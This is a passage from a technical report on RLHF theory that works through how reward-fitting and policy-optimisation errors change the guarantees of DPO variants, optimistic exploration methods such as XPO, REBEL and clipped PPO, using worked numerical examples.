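A short calculation shows why this works and where the errors go. Let e be the root-mean-square error of r̂ on reward differences between pairs from π_ref. The error in the value of any policy, relative to π_ref, is at most √C(π)·e. If π̂ is ε_opt below the maximum, then

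E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ √C(π)·e + λ·C(π) + [ √C(π̂)·e − λ·C(π̂) ] + ε_opt.

The bracket is at most e²/(4λ) for every value of C(π̂). The penalty on the trained policy therefore pays for its own possible overrating. Choosing λ = e/(2√C(π)) and using the earlier bound on e gives

E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ 4.5·√( C(π)·κ·( 2·log(N/δ)/n + ε_fit ) ) + ε_opt.

This bound is almost the same as the one in the previous section, but it requires the data to cover only the comparator. It is not very sensitive to λ. With n = 100,000, log(N/δ) = 20 and ε_fit = 0.001, setting λ as if the fit were exact makes the bound only about 10% larger than it would be with the best λ. Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for exact χ²-regularised RLHF, and we derive the version with solver errors here.

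χPO combines the two stages in one loss. It uses a KL penalty along with the χ² penalty, both with weight β, and the optimum then satisfies

r(x, y) = β·( z + log z ) + a term that depends only on x, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

The logarithm keeps every probability positive, so each policy corresponds to a reward. The linear term heavily penalizes large density ratios. If rewards have range R, the exact optimum never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is 11, compared with 22,000 for a KL penalty alone. In the example with two unseen responses and β = 0.07, the reference policy gives a₂ a probability of 0.05%. The DPO policy for the wrong reward r₂ raises this to 56%, while the χPO optimum for the same reward raises it only to 0.4%. The true reward is 0.495 for the χPO optimum and 0.22 for the DPO policy.

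As in DPO, a half-trained χPO policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, so its whole error is excess loss. Two conditions then make the argument for the two-stage version carry over. The policy class must contain the exact optimum for r*, and no difference between two implicit rewards may exceed some limit V. The second condition is necessary because χPO clips these differences in its loss. With the clip at ±2R, the true error on a pair can be up to 1 + V/R times the error that the loss measures. With β tuned to the comparator, the result is

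E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ 7·(1 + V/R)·√( C(π)·κ′·( 2·log(N/δ)/n + ε_fit ) ),

where κ′ is κ evaluated at twice the reward range and N counts policies. An excess loss of order 1/n therefore preserves the rate, whereas RPO can fail at that level. This tolerance depends on V, however, and gradient training does not enforce a limit on it. If a half-trained network raises a response from one in a million to 1%, the implicit reward of that response is about 1,000 at β = 0.1. With R = 1, the bound is then useless.

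The two-stage version avoids V because a developer can clip r̂ to a known range before optimising the policy. The penalty is now the difficult part, since the optimiser has to estimate C(π) from samples. The same rise in one response's probability, from one in a million to 1%, increases C from 1 to about 101. A batch of 100 responses sampled from π has a 37% chance of missing that response, in which case the estimated penalty is close to that of the reference policy.

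## Optimism with errors repeated in every round

An optimistic learner's solver can make an error in every round because it solves a new optimisation problem whenever labels arrive, while a pessimistic learner solves its problem only once. In the standard analysis, these errors add up. They can be more harmful when an algorithm encourages exploration through a small bonus in its training loss, because a solver can come very close to the minimum while ignoring the bonus.

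### The regret argument

In each of T rounds, the learner samples one response from its current policy π_t and one from π_ref, and a labeller compares them. The regret is the sum of J(π*) − J(π_t) over all rounds, where π* is the Gibbs policy of the true reward. Let V(π, r) again be E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), now with π_ref as the baseline. The standard proof has four steps.

1. The learner keeps every reward whose total log-loss on the labels so far is within about 2·log(NT/δ) of the minimum. With high probability, this set contains r* in every round.
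2. The learner picks the reward r_t in the set and the policy π_t that together give the highest V. The pair (r*, π*) was also available, so V(π_t, r_t) ≥ V(π*, r*).
3. The regret in round t is V(π*, r*) − V(π_t, r*), which is therefore at most V(π_t, r_t) − V(π_t, r*). The KL penalties cancel, leaving the amount by which r_t overrates the responses of π_t relative to those of π_ref.
4. Since r_t fits the earlier comparisons, it can be badly wrong about π_t only if π_t writes something new. The labels from round t make such responses familiar, so large errors cannot recur for long. For linear rewards with d features, the errors over T rounds sum to at most about b·√(dT), up to logarithms, where b² is of order κ·log(NT/δ).

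The average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, even if π_ref almost never writes good responses.

### Inexact solvers

Now suppose that the solver's pair (π_t, r_t) has a V that is ε_t below the maximum, with r_t still in the set. The second step then gives V(π_t, r_t) ≥ V(π*, r*) − ε_t, and the other steps stay the same. Up to constants and logarithms in the first term, the result, derived here, is

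regret ≤ b·√(dT) + Σ ε_t.

A constant ε_t of 0.05 keeps the bound on average regret above 0.05 no matter how long the run lasts. To preserve the 1/√T rate, ε_t has to fall like 1/√t, so the solver must become more accurate as the run goes on.

The first term remains because the fourth step works for any sequence of policies, including badly optimised ones, as long as labellers see responses from the same policies whose regret we count. In the earlier example with two unseen responses, suppose the learner keeps answering a₂ because r₂ gives it reward 1, while labellers see only a₀ and a₃ from an older checkpoint. Those labels never rule out r₂, so the learner loses a reward of 1 per round compared with always answering a₁, even though ε_t is zero.

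The total regret can also equal the sum of the ε_t. If a stalled optimiser always returns a₀ in that example, when the optimistic choice is a₁ or a₂, then ε_t and the regret are both 0.5 in each round, ignoring the KL penalty. Labels never correct the mistake, because the policy never produces the responses that would reveal it.

Excess loss increases regret more than an error in V does. If the learner builds its set around a fitted reward whose average loss is ε_fit above the minimum, the set still contains r*, but it also includes rewards that fit the data worse. Under the fourth step, this adds at most order √(κ·d·ε_fit) to the average regret, again ignoring logarithms. With the logarithms and the constants from the earlier fitting bound, d = 20, κ = 5.1 and T = 100,000, an ε_fit of 0.001 adds about 3, which is more than the whole reward range of 1. Reducing the added term to 0.1 requires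 an ε_fit of about one millionth.

### Average regret and the policy a developer keeps

A bound on average regret implies that at least one round was as good as the average. It doesn't identify that round, and it only weakly limits the regret of the last one, which a developer may well want to deploy. An average regret of 0.01 over 1,000 rounds allows ten rounds with a regret of 1, and the last round may be one of them.

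One safe choice is to keep all T policies and draw one at random for each prompt. Because KL divergence is convex, this mixture has a regularised value at least as high as the average of the individual policies' values. Its error bound depends on the average of the ε_t, so a few failed rounds do little harm. But storing and serving every checkpoint is costly, and Xiong et al. and Xie et al. both use validation data to select a single policy instead.

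Validation by human comparisons can also favor the wrong policy, because a policy can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose policy A's reward is 3 higher than policy B's on 60% of prompts and 5 lower on the other 40%. Under Bradley–Terry, A wins 57% of comparisons, although its average reward is 0.2 lower. A developer who wants the policy with the highest J has to estimate reward differences, for instance by fitting a reward to the validation labels, and account for the KL penalty.

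### A second policy that explores

Xiong and colleagues avoid the joint search over rewards and policies by giving the two responses in each pair different jobs. The main policy π₁ is the Gibbs policy of the maximum-likelihood reward r̂, with no optimism. The exploring policy π₂ maximises the uncertainty Γ(π₂, π₁), which is b times the norm of the difference between the two policies' average features. It must also satisfy

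β·KL(π₂‖π₁) ≤ Γ(π₂, π₁),

so that it moves away from π₁ only as far as the expected information justifies.

Their theorem uses a batch of m = dκ²/ε² pairs per round for a target gap ε, up to constants. The number of rounds T is the smallest number above one with T ≥ d·log T. With high probability there is then a round t₀ whose main policy satisfies

J(π*) − J(π₁) ≲ ε − β·KL(π*‖π₁).

For d = 20, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this means 90 rounds of about 52,000 pairs each, or 4.7 million pairs in total. The theorem includes no assumption about the coverage of π_ref.

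The proof first bounds the main policy's gap by Γ(π*, π₁). It then shows that π* satisfies the constraint on π₂, so Γ(π*, π₁) is at most Γ(π₂, π₁). Finally, since the data cannot keep producing new directions in a d-dimensional space, Γ(π₂, π₁) must be small in at least one round.

This argument requires all three solvers to be exact. The likelihood fit determines b, which is of order 0.1 in the numerical example. An average excess loss of 0.001 on the pooled data would raise b to about 1. The proof uses the exactness of π₁ twice, to bound its gap and to show that π* satisfies the constraint. The comparison between the two uncertainties follows from the exact maximisation over π₂.

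The constraint is the most fragile part. If the main policy has nearly dropped some good responses, KL(π*‖π₁) can be very large while ε_opt stays small. π* then no longer satisfies the constraint, and the exploring policy cannot recover those responses either, because the constraint discourages it from exploring them. For example, π₂ would need a KL divergence of about 13 to put half its probability on a response that has probability 10⁻¹² under π₁, which means a penalty of 1.3 at β = 0.1.

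A different constraint avoids this problem. Let π₂ be any policy whose regularised value under r̂ is at most Γ(π₂, π₁) below that of π₁:

J_r̂(π₁) − J_r̂(π₂) ≤ Γ(π₂, π₁).

When π₁ is the exact Gibbs policy, the left-hand side equals β·KL(π₂‖π₁), so this is the original constraint. When π₁ is approximate, π* still satisfies it, because the true value of π* is at least that of π₁ and Γ limits how far r̂ can misjudge the difference. Both values can be estimated by sampling, without computing Z. If the uncertainty of π₂ is ε_exp below the maximum, the guarantee becomes

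J(π*) − J(π₁) ≤ Γ(π₂, π₁) + ε_opt + ε_exp.

Both the new constraint and this bound are derived here and do not appear in the paper.

The practical substitutes for π₂, such as another checkpoint or a higher sampling temperature, do not come with a bound on ε_exp. If π₂ is nearly identical to π₁, the measured Γ(π₂, π₁) is close to zero in every round, and ε_exp contains all the uncertainty that the learner failed to explore.

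There is also a small gap in how the errors combine. The proof selects round t₀ for its low uncertainty, and the solver's error may be large in that round. But the average uncertainty is also small, so more than half of the rounds have uncertainty at most twice the average (on the proof's logarithmic scale). At least one of these rounds has a total solver error no larger than the median.

Xiong and colleagues prove two related results. With one pair per round, the combined regret of both policies is of order κ·d·√T, which matters if users also receive responses from π₂. If a developer already has varied comparisons, π₂ can be π_ref, which removes ε_exp but brings back a coverage term for π*. They consider this situation realistic for a project like Llama 2, which combined 1.5 million open-source comparisons with 1.4 million new ones.

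### A bonus inside the DPO loss

XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, needs neither an explicit set of rewards nor an uncertainty estimate. The term it adds to the DPO loss, α·Σ log π(ỹ) over past responses ỹ from π_ref, supplies the optimism, as the Gibbs formula shows. If π is the Gibbs policy of r, then

V(π, r) = β log Z − E_ref[r] = −β·E_ref[ log(π/π_ref) ].

If a policy makes reference responses unlikely, its improvement over π_ref is large when measured by its own implicit reward. Averaged over pairs and samples of ỹ, XPO's objective is the log-loss of the implicit reward minus (α/β)·V, up to a constant.

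The theorem assumes policy realizability (π* is in the policy class Π) and a limit V_max on the absolute value of every implicit reward. After T rounds with one pair each, the best of XPO's policies has a gap of at most order

(V_max + R)·e^(2R)·√( C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)/T ),

up to a further logarithm. The coverability coefficient C_cov is the largest density ratio between any policy in the class and the best possible data distribution, which need not be π_ref. For a class of K policies it is at most K, since their average is a valid choice. For linear rewards, d takes its place. Nothing in the bound grows exponentially as β shrinks.

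### Dividing by the optimism coefficient

Suppose the solver's policy in round t has an objective, averaged over pairs, that is ξ_t above the minimum. The published proof uses the exact minimum once, when it compares the objective at π_t with the objective at π*. The comparison now has an extra ξ_t. The next step multiplies everything by β/α to turn the objective back into units of reward, so the bound on the average gap grows by

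(β/α) · (the average of ξ_t over rounds).

This term is derived here and is not in the paper. The rest of the proof still holds for inexact policies because its exploration coefficient is a maximum over all sequences of policies in the class. As with χPO, though, each policy must stay within the limit on implicit rewards.

The theorem sets α/β proportional to 1/√T, so β/α grows like √T. With R = V_max = 1, C_cov = 10, a log term of 20, T = 100,000, and the unknown constant in α assumed to be 1, β/α is about 3,300. A slack of 0.001 then adds 3.3 to a bound that is otherwise about 0.66, and a slack of 0.0002 doubles the bound. To preserve the rate, the slack ξ_t must be of order 1/T.

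With a constant slack ξ, more rounds make this bound worse. A larger α prevents this, at the cost of a larger exploration term. Balancing the two terms leaves a floor of order

(V_max + R)·e^(2R)·√(C_cov·ξ),

which no number of labels can remove. This has the same square-root form as the effect of ε_fit on an offline learner.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* uses a closely related objective. It adds the value function to the likelihood fit, with a sign that makes the learner optimistic online and pessimistic offline, and trains the policy directly through its implicit reward. A proof that compares such an objective at two policies has to divide by the weight on the value, which should enlarge solver error in the same way. According to Xie and colleagues, the paper's sample guarantees cover only linear rewards with whole responses as actions, and they depend exponentially on the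 KL parameter. XPO's guarantee avoids that dependence, but only if the solver is accurate enough for the bonus to matter.

### When the solver ignores the bonus

A solver that minimises only the DPO loss and ignores the bonus still comes close to minimising XPO's objective. It misses the minimum by at most 2αV_max/β per pair, because the log-probabilities of two policies in the class can differ by at most 2V_max/β. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 and an initial α of 10⁻⁵ in their experiments. With V_max = 1, the bound is 0.0002, so a training loss within 0.0002 of the minimum is no evidence that the policy is exploring.

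Xie and colleagues also show how poorly online DPO can perform without exploration. It samples both responses from its current policy and has no exploration bonus. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem on which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

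The problem has two responses, with rewards 1 and 1/2, and the reference policy π_ref gives the better one with probability exp(−1/(8β)). At β = 0.01 this is about one in 268,000, so online DPO almost always draws the worse response twice. Comparing a response with itself gives a DPO loss of log 2 for every policy, so π_ref remains an exact minimiser, and gradient descent that starts there does not move. By direct calculation, the learner loses 0.375 in every such round.

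The class contains only π_ref and π*, so C_cov is at most 2 and learning should be easy. The log-probability of the common response is close to zero under π_ref but about −37.5 under π*, so the bonus favours π* by about 37.5α per pair. With an exact solver, XPO switches to π* after the first round if both responses in that round were the common one, which is almost certain.

With α = 10⁻⁵, however, the difference is only 0.0004. A solver with a larger slack may return π_ref again, in which case XPO collects another uninformative pair and the same thing can happen in the next round. While this continues, both terms of the average objective stay the same, so more data do not increase the difference. An optimization error too small to see on a training curve can therefore make XPO behave like online DPO.

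The experiments don't settle how much the bonus contributes in practice. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with labels from a preference model instead of people. XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 with the bonus and 24.9 without it. Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds. They also set α to zero in the third round and drew both responses from the current policy. Their bound on the exploration coefficient requires one response to come from a fixed policy, and they warn that drawing both from the current policy can fail to explore when β is small.

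### Passing approximate rewards to a standard algorithm

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin instead make the tolerance for reward error part of the theorem. They start from an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards. They call it g(ε)-robust if it still finds a policy within ε of the optimum when every reward it receives is off by up to g(ε). Their objective has no KL penalty.

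An interface between the algorithm and the labellers supplies the rewards. It keeps a set of plausible reward functions and one fixed response for comparison. When the algorithm queries the reward of a new response, the interface checks how much the plausible functions differ on its advantage over the fixed response. If they differ by at most g(ε), the interface returns the value from any of them without querying the labellers. Otherwise it requests repeated comparisons of the two responses, converts the observed win rate into a reward difference and shrinks the set of plausible functions.

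The reward therefore needs to be accurate only on responses the algorithm generates. The algorithm needs no more samples than it would with true rewards. The number of human comparisons does not grow with the number of responses the algorithm generates. It is of order κ²·d²/g(ε)², up to logarithmic factors, where d now measures the complexity of the reward class.

The interface also relies on an exact search for the largest disagreement in the set. If that search can underestimate the disagreement by up to η, the returned reward may be off by g(ε) + η, which exceeds the tolerance. Lowering the threshold to g(ε) − η restores the guarantee but requires more comparisons, provided that η is below g(ε). This adjustment is this report's own derivation. Wang and colleagues assume an exact search and a reward class that contains the true reward.

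The tolerance can be strict when a response consists of many separately rewarded steps. For problems with H steps and small, finite sets of states and actions, it is of order ε/H, because errors add up across steps. For GOLF, an optimistic algorithm for more general function classes, it is of order ε/(√D·H), where D measures the complexity of the problem. With ε = 0.1, D = 20 and H = 500, the two tolerances are about 0.0002 and 0.000045. Treating the whole response as one step makes the tolerance far looser but the set of actions much larger.

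## Guarantees for the gradient and regression steps that are actually run

The bounds so far take ε_fit and ε_opt as inputs. Finding how large these errors are after t training steps requires analysing the training algorithm. Theorists have done this for gradient descent, natural-gradient steps and repeated regressions, though mostly with linear rewards and policies that are simple functions of fixed features.

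### Gradient descent on the preference losses

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the oracles in both pipelines with explicit updates. The reward is again linear, r(x, y) = ⟨ω, φ(x, y)⟩. The policy is log-linear, with π(y|x) proportional to exp⟨θ, ψ(x, y)⟩ for another known feature vector ψ. Each step of the reward fit and of DPO moves the parameters down the gradient of the loss over all n pairs, then projects them onto a ball of fixed radius.

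The policy step in the two-stage pipeline multiplies the gradient of J_r̂ by the pseudo-inverse of ΨΨᵀ, where Ψ is the matrix whose columns are the vectors ψ(x, y) for every training prompt x and every possible response y. This resembles the natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters.

With n = 100,000 and β = 0.1, the published rates give:

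| Step | Error after t steps, up to constants | Steps that divide the error by e |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the reward loss | (1 − 1/n)^t | 100,000 |
| Natural-gradient update of the policy | e^(−(t−1))/β | 1 |
| Gradient descent on the DPO loss | (1/β)·(1 − β/n)^t | 1,000,000 |

The error for the policy update is ε_opt on the training prompts. The error for the other two is the squared distance from the best parameters, measured in a norm weighted by the data. This squared distance bounds ε_fit up to a constant when the minimum lies inside the ball.

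Each gradient step is a pass over the whole dataset, so reducing the DPO error by a factor of 10,000 would take about nine million passes. Rafailov and colleagues trained a reward model for three passes. The β that minimises the statistical part of the DPO bound is of order 1/√n. Nika and colleagues point out that convergence is still exponential at that value. With n = 100,000, however, reducing the error by a factor of e takes about 32 million steps.

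These rates are upper bounds and probably far too pessimistic for many datasets. Near the minimum, gradient descent moves in each direction at a speed proportional to the curvature of the loss, which depends on how much the feature differences in the data vary in that direction. The 1/n factor reflects the worst case, where only one pair carries any information about some direction. If 20 features vary equally, the feature differences have an average squared length of 1, and the reward range and ball radius are both 1, the squared error falls by a factor of e in fewer than 400 steps at the published learning rate, however large n is. The factor β also looks avoidable, because the curvature of the DPO loss is proportional to β² and the learning rate to 1/β², which cancel.

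A direction that appears in only one pair also adds little to the average loss, at most about 0.69/n if the fit starts from zero, so leaving a few such directions unfitted hardly raises ε_fit. But in a network with more parameters than pairs, most pairs may have a direction that appears in no other pair, and the slow directions can then account for most of the loss.

The final guarantee for the two-stage pipeline adds the optimisation errors to a statistical term of order √(d/n), where d is the number of reward features. The reward-fitting error enters as the squared parameter error from the table. By the standard argument, an error in the reward lowers the policy's value in proportion to its size, not its square. Using that argument would replace (1 − 1/n)^t by its square root and double the number of steps needed. The fast-rate argument allows the square but divides it by β.

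These guarantees all require r* to be linear in φ and the reference policy to be log-linear. The policy features must also be rich enough to express every reward in the class, so that the optimal policy is log-linear too. The method is not pessimistic, so its bounds get worse when the data cover any direction of the feature space poorly. Nika and colleagues also consider rewards outside the linear class, but only with exact oracles.

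### Why the policy step can be slow

The policy step looks by far the easiest in the table, but its rate requires the columns of Ψ to be linearly independent. The policy therefore needs at least one parameter for every combination of a training prompt and a possible response. Nika and colleagues consider this condition mild because one can always construct other features for a given dataset, but there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token responses, more than the number of parameters in any network.

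Under this condition, the update reduces to ordinary gradient ascent on a separate score for each response. Let z_t be the scores for one prompt after t steps and z* the scores of the Gibbs policy π_r̂. At the largest learning rate that the theorem allows, a direct calculation gives, up to a shift common to all responses,

z* − z_{t+1} = (I − H_t)(z* − z_t), where H_t = diag(π_t) − π_t π_tᵀ.

Each score changes in proportion to the current probability of its response. In the stalled run described earlier, the rare response had probability 0.000001, so this update would take about 80,000 steps to make it common, even with exact gradients. The published exponent must therefore come with an unstated constant that depends on such probabilities. The theorem's statement also points to one, since it allows arbitrarily small learning rates and no fixed convergence rate could hold for all of them.

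Li and colleagues, whose gradient-norm bound was mentioned above, use the same identity for policies with shared features. With β absorbed into the reward, the gradient of their objective at θ is V(θ)(θ* − θ), where θ* is the true parameter and V(θ) is the average covariance of the features under the current policy. They show that all points with zero gradient have the same objective value on the training prompts, so there are no bad local maxima. But V(θ) shrinks as the policy concentrates on a few responses, which makes the gradient small even far from θ*.

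Their bound turns a gradient norm of δ into an optimisation error of order √δ, plus a remainder for features that the training prompts do not cover. After T steps of gradient ascent, the smallest gradient norm is of order 1/√T, so the optimisation error is of order T^(−1/4). For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt at a time, the error is of order T^(−1/8). Halving these bounds takes 16 and 256 times as many steps, respectively. To match the statistical error from n prompts, the two methods need n² and n⁴ steps, or 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ for 10,000 prompts.

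The guarantee also applies to the iterate with the smallest gradient, not to the last iterate, and finding that iterate requires computing the full gradient at every step. Like Nika and colleagues, Li and colleagues assume that the features of all responses to a prompt are linearly independent, so the number of possible responses to a prompt can't exceed the number of features.

### How sampling changes the speed of online DPO

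When labels arrive during training, the choice of which responses to compare affects how fast DPO converges. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) proves that, with exact gradients, sampling responses uniformly gives linear convergence, while the paper's own online sampler gives quadratic convergence. Linear convergence multiplies the error by a fixed factor at each step, while quadratic convergence roughly squares it, so an error of 0.1 becomes about 0.01 and then 0.0001.

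A calculation for a policy with a separate score per response shows how a sampler can have this effect. The gradient from a pair is proportional to σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ), where Δ* is the true reward difference and Δ the implicit one. For small errors this is about σ′(Δ)·(Δ* − Δ), so pairs on the flat ends of the sigmoid give small gradients. With uniform sampling and a well-chosen learning rate, dividing the error by e takes up to about κ/4 steps, which is 38 for a reward range of 5 and 5,500 for a range of 10. A sampler can cancel the factor σ′(Δ) by drawing each pair with frequency proportional to 1/σ′(Δ). One step can then remove the first-order error, leaving a remainder proportional to the square of the original error.

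Neither rate transfers directly to a language model. Uniform sampling over all strings would almost never produce a sensible response. Sampling both responses from the current policy can explore too little, and in Xie and colleagues' example the gradient stays at zero until the better response is sampled. Exact gradients also average over infinitely many labels. With finitely many, the fitted policy has statistical error that faster convergence doesn't remove, so converging faster reduces the number of optimisation steps but not necessarily the number of labels needed. For practical use, Shi and colleagues adapt their sampler by mixing the logits of different models, and they report an improvement of over 7.4% relative to plain DPO on one safety dataset.

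### Policy optimisation as a series of regressions

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn policy optimisation into a series of least-squares problems. Their algorithm, REBEL, takes a reward r, which may be a learned one. In round t it aims for the policy that maximises

E_π[r] − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_t).

This is the usual regularised objective with the current policy π_t in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β, so η acts as a step size. The optimum is π_t · exp(ηr)/Z. Taking logarithms and subtracting the result for two responses to the same prompt removes Z, as in DPO:

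(1/η)·( log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − log[π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)] ) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

A network cannot satisfy this equation for every pair, so REBEL minimises the average squared difference between the two sides. It draws y from π_t and y′ from a base distribution μ, which can be a fixed dataset or π_t itself.

If the regression is exact for every pair, the next policy is proportional to π_t · exp(ηr), which is the classical mirror descent update. After T exact rounds from π_ref, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(ηTr), the Gibbs policy for β = 1/(ηT). Stopping exact REBEL early is thus equivalent to choosing a larger β. The under-optimised policy in the three-response example has this form.

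The theorem for approximate regression assumes that the expected squared error on new pairs is at most ε in every round. This error can come from finite samples, an unfinished optimisation or a network that cannot fit the rewards. Let C_μ be the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) for the comparator π. With a suitable η, the best of the T policies falls short of the comparator's expected reward by at most order

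1/√T + √(C_μ · ε).

To see where the terms come from, define f_t = (1/η)·log(π_{t+1}/π_t). Round t would have been exact if the reward were f_t, so REBEL performs exact mirror descent on the sequence f_t. If the run starts at π_ref and every f_t has a range of at most A, REBEL's average shortfall under these rewards is at most KL(π‖π_ref)/(ηT) + ηA²/8. A neural network does not enforce this limit on the range by itself.

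The rest of the shortfall comes from the errors of f_t on the reward difference between a response from π and one from π_t. The regression samples one response from π_t and the other from μ. Only the second changes distribution, from μ to π, which multiplies the squared error by at most C_μ. The bound therefore doesn't require coverage of the trained policies.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the rare response 10% of the time. If the comparison policy always gives it, the KL divergence is 2.3, and C_μ is 10 with μ = π_ref. For A = 1 and T = 1,000, the mirror-descent part is at most 0.034 with the best η. A regression error of 0.001 adds 0.1, which further rounds do not reduce.

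Some regression errors do little harm. If the regression in every round captures 90% of each reward difference, the next policy is proportional to π_t · exp(0.9ηr), which is a smaller step in the right direction. But suppose μ gives the best response 0.1% of the time, π_t almost never gives it, and every regression misses that response's reward advantage of 1 over the others. The squared error is only about 0.001, but C_μ is 1,000 for the policy that always gives the best response, so the regression term in the bound and the actual loss are both about 1.

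In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues set μ = π_t, which makes coverage depend on the whole run. If the policy stops producing a good response, C_μ becomes very large and that response may never appear in later regression data. The theorem also measures performance with the reward the algorithm receives, so if that reward is learned, a bound on true performance must also include how much it underrates the comparator and overrates the trained policy.

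On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO's. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, REBEL's Arena-Hard score fell from 34.5 after one round to 30.0 after three, and Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training data.

The theory behind REBEL comes from approximate policy iteration, which is older than RLHF. This method alternates between estimating how good each action is under the current policy and shifting the policy towards better actions, and its theorems bound the effect of the estimation errors. Gao and colleagues take their coverage coefficient from Kakade and Langford's 2002 work on conservative policy iteration. They also show that one Gauss–Newton step on REBEL's regression gives the natural policy gradient. PC-PG (2020), another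 algorithm in this family, adds exploration.

### An error that more data cannot remove

*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) extends PC-PG to human comparisons. Its algorithm, PG-RLHF, handles multi-step decisions with discount factor γ. In each of N phases, it adds the states that the current policy visits to a training mixture and collects M_H comparisons with a baseline policy. It then fits a linear reward and makes T natural-gradient updates, with a bonus for unfamiliar actions. Each update estimates action values with M_S steps of stochastic gradient descent.

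The shortfall of the final policy is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of five terms, shown here without logarithms and other fixed quantities:

| Source of error | Term |
|---|---|
| Transfer error | √( number of actions · ε_bias ) |
| Finite number of policy updates | 1/√T |
| Inexact value estimates | √N / M_S^(1/4) |
| Reward learned from comparisons | √(dN) / M_H^(1/4) |
| Incomplete exploration | d/N |

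More phases reduce the exploration term but increase the value and reward terms. Halving the last four terms together requires doubling N and collecting 64 times as many comparisons per phase. The reward term also contains √κ, which grows exponentially with trajectory length because κ depends on the trajectory's total reward.

The transfer error, ε_bias, differs in not depending on any sample size. The algorithm approximates the value of each action by a linear function of its features, and training estimates the function with the lowest average error on the training mixture. ε_bias is that function's squared error in the situations the optimal policy would reach. More data improve the estimate of the function but do not reduce this error.

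For example, suppose two actions in different situations have the same features but values of 0.5 and 1, and the first makes up 99% of the training mixture. With infinite data, the best fit predicts 0.505 for both. The squared error on the second action is then 0.245, which matters if the optimal policy relies on that action. More data from this mixture would not reduce the error, but a different mixture or better features could. ε_bias is zero when there is a separate parameter for every situation-action pair, or when the true values are linear in the features.

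The factor for the number of actions makes the transfer term large for language models. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, 1/(1 − γ) is 500 and ε_bias is only one millionth, the term is about 112, while the total reward is at most 500. The PG-RLHF experiments don't test this term, because they use 22 states, five actions and a separate feature for each state-action pair, which makes ε_bias zero.

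Du and colleagues assume an exact likelihood fit in the linear version. Their version for two-layer neural networks also trains the reward by stochastic gradient descent, so ε_fit enters the bound through the number of gradient steps. The ε_fit term falls as the inverse eighth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps. A separate approximation error falls as the inverse sixteenth root of the network's width, so halving it takes a network 65,536 times as wide, and other terms in the bound grow with the width.

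### Exact DPO inside an outer loop

Some convergence results concern only the outer part of a training procedure. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) seek the policy with the highest regularised reward among those whose expected cost, such as harmfulness, stays below a limit. They first train a DPO model on reward comparisons. In each of K further rounds, they use a modified DPO loss on cost comparisons to find the best policy for reward minus λ times cost, estimate that policy's cost from new labels, and raise λ if the cost is too high.

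For a policy drawn at random from the K rounds, the shortfall in regularised reward and the violation of the limit are both at most order 1/√K, plus errors from the cost estimates and the finite preference data. The proof covers the updates of λ but assumes that every DPO minimisation is exact. It also uses a separate parameter for each prompt-response pair and considers only policies with bounded implicit rewards and costs. The paper says this last restriction can be omitted in practice. It leaves parameterised policies to future work because they can make the problem non-convex.

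Solver errors have different effects in the two stages. If a round stops fitting the cost early, the objective multiplies the resulting cost error by λ. Undertraining the reward model in the first stage is worse in one respect, because every later round uses the same faulty reward, so increasing K cannot average out the error.

### What theory covers for clipped PPO

PPO as developers run it combines several approximations at once. In the usual version for language models, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each token is an action. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and Â its estimated advantage over an average token. Training maximises the average of

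min( ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·Â ),

so a sample stops contributing once its ratio has moved past the clip range in the direction that Â favours. The advantages depend on the reward score, the KL penalty and the predictions of a learned value head, which have errors of their own.

Gao and colleagues emphasise that clipping does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. Clipping can stop one sample from pushing its own ratio further, but updates from other samples can still move that ratio because they change the same network. The permitted changes also compound over a response. With c = 0.2, a 500-token response in which every ratio is 1.2 becomes about 4 × 10³⁹ times as likely. The coverage arguments need a limit on the density ratios of whole responses, and the clip range does not provide a useful one.

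Modified versions of clipped PPO have global convergence proofs. *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) gives the first convergence rate for a neural variant of clipped PPO, though neural rates already existed for PPO with a KL penalty. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) proves that the best of T iterates has error of order 1/√T and that the clip range affects only the constant. Its analysis separates policy improvement from the neural network, which learns the improved policy by regression. In this respect, the variant is closer to REBEL than to standard PPO code, which takes gradient steps directly on the clipped loss.

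*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified algorithm, PPO-Lite. For softmax policies with linear scores, it bounds the number of samples and gradient steps needed, provided that the clip range is wide enough that clipping never takes effect. A second result allows clipping to take effect, but it assumes an approximate oracle, in the form of an inner procedure that optimises the loss to a required accuracy, and does not bound the number of steps this procedure takes.

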